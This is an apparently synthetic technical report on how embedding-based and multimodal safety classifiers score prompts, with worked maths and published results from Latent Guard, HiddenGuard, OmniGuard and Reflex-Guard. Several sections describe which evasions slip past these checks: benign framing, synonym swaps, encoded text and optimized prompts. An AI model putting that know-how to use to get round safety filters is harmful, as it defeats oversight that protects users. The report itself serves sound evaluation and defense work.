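# Embedding-based and multimodal safety classifiers for prompts: what they detect and where they miss implied intent

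## What is a safety classifier for prompts, and what is implied intent?

A safety classifier is a program that labels text or images as safe or unsafe, often with a score and a category of harm such as violence or fraud. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators run these programs on prompts, which are the text, images or both that a user gives the system, and many also run them on the system's outputs. The label helps determine whether a request goes ahead.

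In this report, "implied intent" means a harmful aim that a reader can infer from a prompt although no part of the prompt states it. Such an aim is hard for classifiers to detect because each part of the prompt may look ordinary.

### The path of one request

When a user asks ChatGPT for a picture, a language model first compares the request with the company's policy, and the service refuses requests that break it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about prompt intent as well as content rules, examines the text together with any picture the user has uploaded. The image generator runs only after these checks, and the second model examines the finished image before the user sees it. Checks on the request make up the prompt layer, and checks on uploaded or generated pictures make up the image layer.

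Text services work similarly. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that runs both the prompt and the model's answer through a set of classifiers. Other products check only the prompt. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) labels a request before any answer exists, so it can use only the user's input and the policy it learned in training. Less commonly, a classifier runs during generation. Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) attached a small classifier to the noise that the generator predicts along the way, so that the system can stop before the picture is complete.

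The model's own behaviour is a further safeguard between the check on the prompt and the check on the output. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some train them to respond in subtler ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to choose among a full answer, a high-level answer without usable detail, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative. Such training can have a large effect. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Before the safety checks removed any images, 22.0% of those generated in the ordinary mode broke the policy, compared with 6.7% in the "thinking" mode, where the model tends to turn a bad request into an acceptable one.

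A harmless answer does not prove that the model refused, since a model can comply with a bad request and still produce nothing dangerous. Two text moderation tools, *WildGuard* (2024) and *GLiGuard* (2026), therefore label the harmfulness of the prompt, the harmfulness of the response and refusal separately. Having several safeguards also affects how strict each one has to be. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence, because Anthropic and its business customers have their own safeguards.

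### From word lists to checks on meaning

The oldest kind of check is a list of forbidden words. It is fast, takes little computation, and makes it easy to see why something was blocked. It also blocks harmless text. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene string of letters. Better matching helps a little. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which presents a family of video-generating models from NVIDIA, describes a list that matches root forms, so it also catches plurals and past tenses. But the list still doesn't take the meaning of a sentence into account, so a person can get past it by choosing a different word.

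Checks on meaning are meant to close that gap, and many of them use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. The model that produces it, called an encoder, is trained to place similar content close together, so two sentences about a birthday party should get similar numbers even if they share no words. A text-embedding check judges a prompt by the position of its embedding, for instance by measuring how close it is to the embeddings of forbidden concepts. It blocks the prompt when the similarity reaches a set threshold.

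*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) compared a word list with an embedding check on prompts for image generators, half of them safe and half unsafe. When the unsafe prompts contained the listed words, the word list labelled 80.5% of all prompts correctly and the embedding check 86.8%. When synonyms replaced the listed words, the word list's accuracy fell to 54.9%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while the embedding check's fell only to 82.8%.

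Word lists are still useful. On a second set of concepts, which the embedding check had not met in training, the word list scored 89.5% against the embedding check's 86.7% when prompts used the listed words. With synonyms, the word list's score dropped to 48.2%. Lists work well on exact matches, which may be why designers tend to keep them and add another check after them. The Cosmos developers use a word list as a first line of defence and leave what they call semantically complex prompts to a language model.

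In *EGS*, Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate mixture of keywords and a classifier, which they built and deployed for schools. They collected about 20,000 harmful keywords and found that matching all of them raised too many false alarms. So for each word, they divided the odds of it appearing in an unsafe text by the odds of it appearing in a safe one. The words with the highest ratios trigger the first screen. The rest count only after a classifier has examined the context. The classifier is also meant to catch irony, metaphorical abuse and swapped words, which keyword filters typically miss. It gives each query a probability of harm. The system blocks queries above 0.92 and lets through those at 0.04 or below. It sends the rest to the tutoring model with guidance suited to the topic, because they reason that a pupil who asks an awkward question is often just curious.

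### Guard models and multimodal classifiers

A guard model is a language model, or a model that handles both language and images, trained to label content under a written safety policy. Some guard models, such as HaloGuard, produce a label and a category. Others answer a question about the content. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that receives the content and a plain-language description of a safety concern. The model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" becomes a score between 0 and 1, which the operator compares with a threshold. An operator with unusual rules can therefore rewrite the question without retraining the model. A reasoning guard is a guard model that writes out an analysis before giving its label.

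Shieldstral is also a multimodal classifier because it accepts text, an image or both. Multimodal safety classifiers take text and images as input, and sometimes audio or video. They don't necessarily account for how the text and image relate to each other.

### Recall, precision, false alarms and F1

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. A miss is an unsafe case that the classifier labels safe, and a false alarm is a safe case that it labels unsafe. Suppose testers try a classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with this result:

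| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful prompts | 90 | 10 (misses) |
| 100 harmless prompts | 5 (false alarms) | 95 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 5 out of 100, or 5%. Precision starts from the flags instead: of the 95 prompts that the classifier flagged, 90 were in fact harmful, which gives 94.7%. (Precision depends on the mix of prompts, and falls when harmful ones are rare.)

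F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.92. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier needs to do well on both to get a high score. If it flagged all 200 prompts, it would have 100% recall but only 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the operator of the example classifier raised it until only 70 harmful prompts and 1 harmless prompt scored above it, precision would rise to 98.6%, but recall would drop to 70% and F1 to 0.82. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm misses and false alarms each cause, which F1 doesn't measure. The participants in the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, advise developers in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) to expect both kinds of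 error and to adjust the threshold to suit the application.

All these measures treat the testers' labels as correct. Fei and colleagues' system for schools scored an F1 of 0.904 on XSTest, a public test of whether classifiers wrongly flag harmless prompts, while a general-purpose guard model scored 0.951. The researchers attribute the gap to their system's policy of holding back some mature or historical questions that are fine for adults, which XSTest counts as false alarms.

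### Stated and implied intent

In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic says that Claude should explain how to whittle a knife to someone who asks, but not to someone who adds that the knife is for killing their sister. The second person states their intent, so a classifier only has to connect it with the request. When intent is implied, the harmful aim is unstated but can be present in at least four ways.

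Benign framing puts harmless-looking context around a request. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) mentions fictional scenarios, role-play, educational settings and long narratives. In a mild case, a pupil might ask for a complete essay "to study as a model" but want their own name and tomorrow's date at the top. Those details suggest that the pupil plans to hand it in as their own homework. Still, a classifier can't treat the framing alone as evidence of bad intent. Anthropic points out that writers have good reasons to explore crime and abuse in fiction, but that some people use fiction to disguise harmful requests.

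In description without naming, a user describes something by its features and leaves out the word that would reveal the intent. For example, a user might request a portrait of a colleague with a round red nose, a painted smile and enormous shoes. The prompt doesn't mention clowns or ridicule, but most people would see that the picture is a joke mocking the colleague.

Harm can also come from a combination of parts that are each safe. *ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in pairs of text and image. Telling a joke is harmless and so is a picture of people in mourning, but a plan to tell the joke there is offensive. Bringing chrysanthemums to a wedding is a kind gesture unless the guests come from a culture that associates the flowers with mourning, and recognizing the problem takes knowledge that neither the text nor the picture supplies. In other pairs, a remark about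 "odd clothing" changes its meaning when the picture shows ethnic dress, a visual symbol can stand for contempt, and a phrase about following someone becomes a threat next to a shadowy figure. A user can also spread the parts of a harmful task over several messages.

In the remaining case, the evidence is context outside the prompt, such as earlier messages or facts about the sender. For example, someone who requests a friendly note asking a colleague which day she will be out of the office might be planning a surprise party or might want to look through her desk. Calling the second intent "implied" stretches the term, because a reader could infer it only by knowing more than the prompt says. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender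 in a million would misuse the result. Others are acceptable even if most senders mean ill, because the result would help them do so little harm.

### Intent, wording and outcome

The user's aim, the wording of the prompt and the effect of the output are separate things. A history teacher who asks for a wartime propaganda poster has a good aim, but the prompt sounds alarming and the poster would work as propaganda no matter who displayed it. With the pupil's essay, the prompt and the text of the essay are both innocent, and only the use is dishonest.

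Developers can collect labels for a prompt's wording and outcome, but they cannot directly observe what its writer wanted. Even Ferrao and colleagues, who set out to record intent, had annotators infer it from the prompt alone, describe it in a sentence and then judge whether the prompt was harmful. On prompts labelled by more than one person, agreement on harm had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The new labels matched those of the original dataset for 72% of prompts. These were deliberately hard cases, where implied intent matters most, chosen because an earlier classifier had been unsure about them. Annotators should disagree less on ordinary prompts.

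Other researchers label prompts by their outcomes. Yang and colleagues define a prompt as unsafe if the generator makes an unsafe image from it, whatever the wording. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar change in OpenAI's rules on wrongdoing. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice for it, and is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. Under the new rules, intent matters only if the user clearly states a wish to do harm, in which case the model should refuse even information that it could otherwise give.

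For prompts with pictures, *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) labels the image, the request and the response separately, since a user can make a harmful request about a harmless photograph and the model can still respond safely. Three existing guard models labelled the requests and responses, and they frequently disagreed. The paper sorts their combined labels into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe with disputed cases in between, instead of taking a majority vote.

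A classifier trained on any of these labels learns about users' aims only indirectly, through the wording and outcomes that tend to go with them. The choice of label also changes what counts as a miss. If an innocently worded prompt leads a generator to produce a gory picture, passing that prompt is a mistake under Yang and colleagues' definition but not under one based on wording. Neither definition depends on whether the user wanted the gore.

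## How does a text-embedding check reach a decision?

A text-embedding check uses an encoder to turn a prompt into a single point in a high-dimensional space, then applies a fixed rule to that point. The encoder does most of the computation, and the rule can be simple enough to calculate by hand.

### From words to a score

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder then gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. These vectors depend on context, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. To get one vector for the whole prompt, many encoders average the token vectors, which is called mean pooling. If h₁ to hₙ are the vectors of the n tokens, their mean is

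m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The program then divides m by its length ‖m‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

x = m / ‖m‖

The result has length one, so embeddings differ only in direction. The example code for sentence-transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a small general-purpose encoder, runs these steps in the same order.

Some encoders put a special token at the start of the text and use its vector as the summary instead of averaging the token vectors. The two methods are easy to confuse. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) gives the averaging formula for its text-embedding check, but the settings file of its encoder, BAAI's *bge-small-en-v1.5*, selects the first token's vector and turns averaging off. The paper's code calls a library that normally follows this file, so its results probably come from the first-token vector. An operator has to use the same method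 in training and in service. Cloudflare hosts a copy of *bge-small-en-v1.5* that offers both methods, and its documentation warns that the two kinds of embedding are not compatible.

There are two common ways to get a score from the embedding. One is to measure how close it is to another embedding, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, the similarity equals the dot product.

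The other way is to train a classifier. The simplest kind, logistic regression, learns one weight for each dimension of the embedding and a constant called the bias. It computes

z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where w holds the weights and b is the bias. The second formula squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. During training, the program adjusts w and b so that p comes out high for prompts labelled harmful and low for the others. In service, the check blocks a prompt if p is at or above the threshold.

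A toy case with two dimensions shows the whole calculation. Suppose that each word is a token and that the prompt "shoot him" has the token vectors (5, 1) and (3, 5). Their mean is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the embedding is (0.8, 0.6). With weights (6, −2), bias −1 and threshold 0.25, the check computes

z = 6 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 2.6

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.6)) = 0.93

and blocks the prompt. Now take "shoot him a text message before lunch tomorrow". Suppose the first two vectors stay the same and each of the six new words has the vector (1, 7). The mean is (1.75, 6), which has length 6.25, so the embedding is (0.28, 0.96). This gives

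z = 6 × 0.28 − 2 × 0.96 − 1 = −1.24

p = 1 / (1 + exp(1.24)) = 0.22

and the prompt passes. A word list that contained "shoot" would have blocked both.

The second prompt passes narrowly, and a threshold of 0.2 would have stopped it. The two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they are fairly close even though one prompt is a threat and the other a chore. In a real encoder, the vectors for "shoot" and "him" would also change with the new context, which should help to separate the two prompts. But the average gives every token the same weight, so the other words shift the embedding whatever their purpose.

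The score p depends on the mix of prompts in training, so a score of 0.22 doesn't mean that 22% of such prompts are harmful. If half of the training prompts were harmful but only one in a thousand is harmful once the classifier is deployed, the scores will tend to greatly overestimate the real risk. They can still rank prompts from less to more suspicious, which is all that a threshold needs.

### A classifier on a general sentence embedding

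Reflex-Guard works much like the toy example, but with 384 dimensions instead of two. Its encoder has about 33 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), while a typical guard model has billions. Ahmed and colleagues trained only the classifier, on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. They used validation results to choose the default threshold of 0.25.

They tried seven kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees, which add up many small sets of yes-or-no rules, and a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the five training prompts closest to the new one and uses their labels. Logistic regression can only divide the embedding space with a flat boundary, while the others can draw curved or broken ones. The best boosted trees reached an F1 of 0.955, only slightly above logistic regression's 0.942, so the encoder had already separated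 most of the harmful prompts from the harmless ones in that test.

A general encoder doesn't always separate safe and unsafe prompts so well. It is trained to group texts by meaning, and a harmless prompt can share nearly all of its meaning with a harmful one. For *Latent Guard*, Liu and colleagues plotted embeddings from CLIP, a pair of encoders that place text and images in a shared space. Many image generators use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. The safe and unsafe prompts were mixed together in the plot, partly because the test was deliberately hard. Each unsafe prompt had a safe twin with most of the same words, such as "a man gets kissed" for "a man gets murdered".

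### Distance to a list of unsafe concepts

A check can also compare each input with stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. The safety checker for Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, is an early public example. It uses CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, to measure how close an image is to a concept. The checker examines finished images rather than prompts, but later prompt checks use much the same rule.

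The code from Hugging Face (2023), the company whose software library includes the checker, stores 17 concept vectors and a separate threshold for each. For every concept it computes

score = cos(image, concept) − threshold + adjustment

and flags the picture if any of the 17 scores is above zero. The adjustment is normally zero. Three further vectors, for "special care" concepts, can raise it to 0.01. A match with one of these doesn't flag the picture by itself, but it makes the 17 main comparisons slightly stricter. If a concept had a threshold of 0.200, for example, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 would normally pass, but after a special-care match its score would be 0.005 and the checker would flag it. One version of the function then replaces the picture with a black one.

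The code shows the rule but not the concepts, since nobody can read a concept's name from its vector. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a contributor on Hugging Face's site, proposed adding to the generator's documentation that the developers set the weights by hand and hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The checker's own documentation, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, has "More information needed" in most of its fields. This secrecy left operators unsure what they were filtering. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reported in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the filter was meant to stop sexual content but did not check for violence. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) left the checker out of its experiments because of the checker's high false-alarm rate, though it described the checker as suitable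 for warning users.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes another image check, Q16, which compares a picture's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of stored embeddings, one of which stands for "safe". Q16 turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to one, and flags the picture if the most probable entry isn't the safe one. It therefore doesn't need a separate threshold for each concept, and the outcome depends on which entry is closest, even if none is very close.

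### Latent Guard's learned space

Latent Guard, from 2024, applies the concept-list design to prompts for image generators. It trains a new embedding space in which a prompt lies near the concepts it contains. The system, built around CLIP and tested with Stable Diffusion v1.5, is now dated, but its experiments show unusually clearly which parts of the design matter.

CLIP's text encoder, which Liu and colleagues left unchanged, first produces vectors for the tokens of the prompt and of the concept. A small added network then compares the two by cross-attention. It computes a query Q from the concept, and a key K and a value V from each token of the prompt. The prompt's embedding for that concept is built from

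A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

h = A V

where d is the size of the vectors and softmax turns the raw scores into weights that add up to one. Tokens whose keys match the query get more weight in the average. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should go to "murdered" and little to "a" or "man". Unrelated words should therefore dilute the signal less than they do under mean pooling. The network runs 16 of these comparisons in parallel and merges the results. The prompt gets a different embedding for every concept on the list, and the check blocks it if any of them comes close enough to its concept.

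The training method is contrastive, meaning that the network learns from matching and non-matching examples. Each concept in a batch comes with an unsafe prompt that contains it and a safe rewrite of that prompt. For one concept, the standard form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/T) / (exp(s⁺/T) + Σ exp(s⁻/T)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the concept and its own unsafe prompt, the matching prompt, and the sum runs over the similarities s⁻ between the concept and the non-matching prompts. The non-matching prompts are the safe rewrite, the other safe prompts in the batch and the unsafe prompts for other concepts. T is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. If there were only one non-matching prompt and it was as close to the concept as the matching prompt, the fraction would be one half and the loss 0.69.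 The loss approaches zero as the matching prompt moves closer to the concept and the others move away.

No public dataset paired unsafe prompts with concepts in this way, so Liu and colleagues made one with a language model. It contains 226,104 prompts covering 723 harmful concepts. They trained on 578 of the concepts and kept the other 145 for testing. Training took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

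The area under the curve, or AUC, allows checks to be compared without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a check scores a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When prompts contained the listed words, Latent Guard had an AUC of 0.985, against 0.697 for a direct comparison of CLIP embeddings. When synonyms replaced those words, Latent Guard's AUC fell to 0.914 and the direct comparison's fell to 0.587.

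The researchers then removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. Removing cross-attention lowered the AUC on synonyms only from 0.914 to 0.908, but lowered it from 0.908 to 0.818 on prompts that an optimization program had altered to evade filters. Removing the safe rewrites lowered the AUC on synonyms to 0.607. So the ability to recognize a concept expressed in other words came mostly from the paired training data rather than cross-attention.

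The results were weaker on prompts that other researchers had collected. Latent Guard labelled 79.4% of prompts correctly on one set and 70.1% on another, even though Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold on each set. An ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier with the same training data scored 73.7% and 65.4%. Latent Guard's advantage depended on a long list of concepts. With half of them removed, its accuracy fell to 60.0% and 62.9%, below the ordinary classifier's.

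Latent Guard did worse in a later test by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024). *Detecting and Interpreting NSFW Prompts in Text-to-Image Models Through Uncovering Harmful Semantics* reports that it caught 50.2% of unsafe prompts and flagged 14.0% of harmless ones. ("NSFW", or "not safe for work", covers sexual, violent and hateful content in the paper.) Latent Guard's accuracy was 76%, but the published rates imply that about a quarter of the prompts were unsafe, so a program that passed everything would have scored about 75%. Wang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, but the result fits with the drop that Liu and colleagues had already seen on unfamiliar prompts.

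*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) still uses the concept-list design, but it compares a prompt with its 11 nearest unsafe concepts instead of relying on a single match. For one clearly explicit prompt, the similarities to those 11 concepts ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.59. When a prompt is flagged, the system locates the harmful part and re-encodes it so that the generator can still make a picture, rather than blocking the prompt.

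### Classifiers on internal representations

A text encoder builds its embedding in layers, and useful information can be lost before the final layer. Wang and colleagues found that the final CLIP embeddings of harmless and unsafe prompts overlapped too much for a reliable boundary, while the outputs of some intermediate layers separated them clearly. Their system, HiddenGuard, therefore uses the encoder's intermediate outputs to judge prompts.

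Each layer of the encoder contains several attention heads, small units that gather information from the tokens. In CLIP's text encoder, only the marker at the end of the text receives information from the whole prompt. HiddenGuard calculates what each head adds to the vector of that marker. Wang and colleagues then used linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, to find the direction in which harmful and harmless prompts differ most clearly for that head. If c is the head's contribution and u is this direction, the head's score is

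score = (c · u) / ‖u‖

HiddenGuard averages the scores of all heads in all layers and, by default, flags the prompt if the average is above zero. Each score is a dot product like the one in the toy example, taken at a different point inside the encoder. Some heads respond mainly to violence and others to hate or sexual content, so the average can pick up a kind of harm that a single head would miss.

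HiddenGuard caught 96.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 0.9% of harmless ones. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues also set each check's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts. HiddenGuard then caught 96.9% of the unsafe prompts, OpenAI's moderation service caught 49.7%, and Latent Guard caught 16.9%. OpenAI's service is at some disadvantage because it classifies text in general, while HiddenGuard works inside the encoder that the image generator uses.

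The same approach works with a chatbot's language model. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a small classifier on a large model's internal vectors. (An unrelated system, also called *OmniGuard* (2025), is a reasoning guard for text, images, video and audio.) They wanted a check that would still work when a prompt arrived in a less common language, or as a picture or a recording. So they looked for the layer where the model represents a sentence in much the same way whatever language it is in. For each layer they calculated

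U = average similarity of true translation pairs − average similarity of mismatched pairs

A high U means that a sentence and its translation lie close together while unrelated sentences lie further apart. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the score for natural languages peaked at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues averaged the token vectors at that layer and trained a network with two hidden layers to label the resulting averages. On four sets of toxic text, the classifier's average accuracy was 73.4% with layer 57 and 59.1% with the last layer.

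The check averaged 86.4% across six multilingual benchmarks, against 83.2% for PolyGuard, the strongest guard model in the comparison. It used about 103,000 training examples, while PolyGuard used 1.91 million. Versions for models that accept pictures or speech reached 88.3% on images and 93.1% on audio.

These averages favour checks that flag many prompts, because many of the benchmarks contain few or no harmless prompts, and accuracy on such a set is essentially recall. Another model in the test flagged almost nothing and scored below 1% on several benchmarks, yet it got 49% and 50% on two sets of toxic comments, so about half the texts in those sets must be harmless. On these two sets, PolyGuard did slightly better than OmniGuard, scoring 78.3% and 76.5% against 76.7% and 75.1%. OmniGuard's advantage over PolyGuard in the averages therefore seems to come from catching more harm, not from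 telling harmful and harmless text apart more accurately.

The check also depends on the underlying model. If the model can't process a language, a picture or a recording well, its embeddings give the classifier little useful information.

### Cost

All three designs need little compute compared with a guard model, especially when they reuse calculations the service already has to do. But the published running times are hard to compare because they come from different machines and cover different steps.

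| Check | Published time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex-Guard (Ahmed and colleagues) | 37.6 ms per prompt | 35.3 ms for the embedding and 2.3 ms for the fastest classifier |
| Latent Guard (Liu and colleagues) | about 1 ms per prompt with 578 concepts | Only the added network; the generator encodes the prompt anyway |
| Latent Guard, retested (Wang and colleagues) | 168 ms per prompt | No breakdown given |
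| HiddenGuard (Wang and colleagues) | 0.64 ms per prompt | No breakdown given |
| OmniGuard (Verma and colleagues) | 0.04 s, apparently for a whole set of 520 prompts | Only the small classifier; the chatbot processes the prompt anyway |

In Reflex-Guard, the encoder takes nearly all of the processing time, so a faster classifier would hardly help. With logistic regression as the classifier, a full request took 53 ms on average, but the slowest 1% took 326 ms or more. Ahmed and colleagues report 255 ms for Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta.

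OmniGuard took 0.04 seconds to process 520 prompts, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest guard model and 87 seconds for Llama Guard 3. But only someone who can read the model's internal vectors can use this method, so Verma and colleagues restrict it to open models. In principle, a company that runs its own closed model could use it too, but its customers could not.

### Adding a category

An operator can extend a concept list by adding a word or phrase and storing its embedding, without retraining the network. Latent Guard detected new concepts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.944 on the 145 concepts absent from its training data, against 0.985 on concepts used in training. The list still has to be thorough. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the concepts on the list, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 81.0% for concepts used in training, but from 86.7% to 62.0% for new ones.

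A longer list also makes false alarms more likely, because a single match is enough to block a prompt. If each concept wrongly matched one in 10,000 harmless prompts, independently of the others, a list of 578 concepts would block about 5.6% of harmless prompts. Some categories also don't fit on a list at all. An intention to humiliate a colleague, unlike blood, may not correspond to any part of a prompt.

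If someone collects and labels examples, a trained classifier can learn a category that is hard to name. To add such a category to a system like Reflex-Guard, the operator would retrain the small classifier and leave the encoder unchanged. HiddenGuard also needs new examples, which the operator uses to recalculate the direction for each head.

The number of examples a classifier needs depends on how far the new cases are from the ones it was trained on. Verma and colleagues tested OmniGuard on harmful requests written as computer code, a format absent from its training data. Accuracy started near 50% and rose to almost 100% after fewer than five examples. A new kind of harm might take more examples, because these requests put familiar kinds of harm in a new format.

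### What the operator can inspect

An operator can read every weight in a logistic regression classifier, but the 384 dimensions of a sentence embedding have no defined meanings, so the operator can't tell from a large weight why a prompt was flagged. Reflex-Guard and OmniGuard both give a score for harm without a reason. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, an operator could at least look up the five training prompts that decided the label.

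A concept list gives a more useful answer because the operator can see which entry matched. In Latent Guard's tests, the closest concept was the right one for 93.1% of unsafe prompts. The operator can also spot an entry that causes false alarms and remove it. The Stable Diffusion checker also works from a list, but the code from Hugging Face returns only a yes-or-no result for each picture. An operator who changed the code to show the matches would see index numbers instead of names, because the developers kept the concepts secret.

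HiddenGuard offers the most detail. It traces the score back through the attention heads and highlights the words that contributed most. It can also weaken the harmful direction inside the encoder step by step and generate a picture at each stage. In one example, which used a prompt for a nude, the figure gradually became acceptable while the rest of the scene stayed much the same. This suggests that the direction represents the forbidden content. Highlighting works best when the harm is concentrated in a few words. If the harm comes from how ordinary words combine, the highlighted words may look harmless to a reviewer.

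## What do text-embedding checks catch, and what do they miss?

In published tests, text-embedding checks catch most prompts that openly make a harmful request, even when the prompt also contains meaningless text. They do much worse when harmless-looking context surrounds the request. Reflex-Guard, published in August 2026, shows both patterns, although some of its reported figures are inconsistent with one another.

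### What Reflex-Guard caught

Of the seven classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues trained, a form of boosted decision trees did best at the default threshold of 0.25, with a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 95.2%. The nearest-neighbour classifier had the highest precision, 96.3%, but caught only 86.0% of harmful prompts.

Five of the seven versions averaged less than 100 milliseconds per request, and the other two took 117 and 194. The researchers also list a recall of 95.2% for the guard model Llama Guard 2, but they took that number from earlier work instead of running the model on their own prompts, so it is weak evidence of which system catches more.

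They then gave the best version three groups of harmful prompts in forms that were absent from its training data:

| Group | Prompts | Mean score | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text added | 60 | 0.79 | 100% | 100% |
| Encoded text, decoded before the check | 100 | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Benign framing | 60 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

The result for encoded text depends on a preprocessing step that turns it back into plain language. Without that step, the check caught 7% of the encoded prompts.

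At the default threshold, the check caught none of the prompts with benign framing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.03 when the preprocessor finds signs of a research or teaching context, and 0.25 otherwise. The lower threshold leaves little margin, since the check caught 75% of the framed prompts at 0.04, 33% at 0.06 and none at 0.07.

The lower threshold may not work as well in service. The researchers chose it after seeing how these 60 prompts scored, and they report no result on a fresh set. They also had no matching group of harmless prompts. Genuine teachers and researchers mention teaching or research in their requests too, and the test doesn't show how many of those requests a threshold of 0.03 would block.

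The groups are also small. A check that caught 95% of all such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of catching 60 out of 60.

### Figures that do not fit together

The paper describes a test set of 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. A recall of 95.9% means that the check caught about 2,463 of the harmful prompts, and a precision of 95.2% means that it also flagged about 124 harmless ones. Yet Ahmed and colleagues report that none of the 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027, which is far below the threshold of 0.25. Precision should then have been 100%, so the two results can't describe the same test.

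The accuracy figures offer a clue. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, the share of harmful prompts in a test must be

share = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

The first term in the square brackets counts misses and the second counts false alarms, both per harmful prompt. The best classifier's accuracy of 95.4% gives a harmful share of about 51%, and the other six classifiers give the same result. But 56% of the prompts in the stated test set are harmful, compared with 50.9% of the whole collection of 30,568 prompts.

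So the headline results probably come from a random split of the whole collection, in which the training and test prompts share their sources. That would be an easier test than the one described in the paper. It would also put the best version's false-alarm rate at about 5% of harmless prompts.

The reported scores for prompts with benign framing are also inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues write that most were between 0.019 and 0.023, but they also report that a threshold of 0.03 caught all of these prompts, when it would have missed most of them at those scores. The catch rates at different thresholds imply scores between 0.03 and 0.07, which fits the reported mean of 0.05. Either way, the check missed every framed prompt at a threshold of 0.25, but it is unclear whether lowering the threshold would solve the problem. If the scores were around 0.02, they overlapped with those of harmless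 prompts, and no threshold would separate the two groups cleanly.

### Did the classifier learn harm or the source?

Reflex-Guard's harmless training prompts all came from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary chatbot instructions, and its harmful ones all came from an Anthropic collection of red-teaming prompts, which people write to try to get harmful answers out of a model. The two collections probably differ in tone and format as well as in harm, so a classifier could score well by recognizing which collection a prompt came from.

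The stated test set only partly solves this problem. Its harmful prompts came from three other collections, but its harmless ones came from AlpacaEval again. A classifier that passed anything resembling AlpacaEval and flagged everything else would do very well on it without detecting harm. It might also produce the pattern in the table above, because a prompt full of meaningless text looks nothing like an AlpacaEval instruction, while a polite request in a research setting looks a lot like one. The published results can't rule this out. A test on harmless prompts from another source would help to settle it.

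Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a classifier's performance can depend on the source of the prompts. Fomin combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal vectors, much as OmniGuard does. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the overall AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

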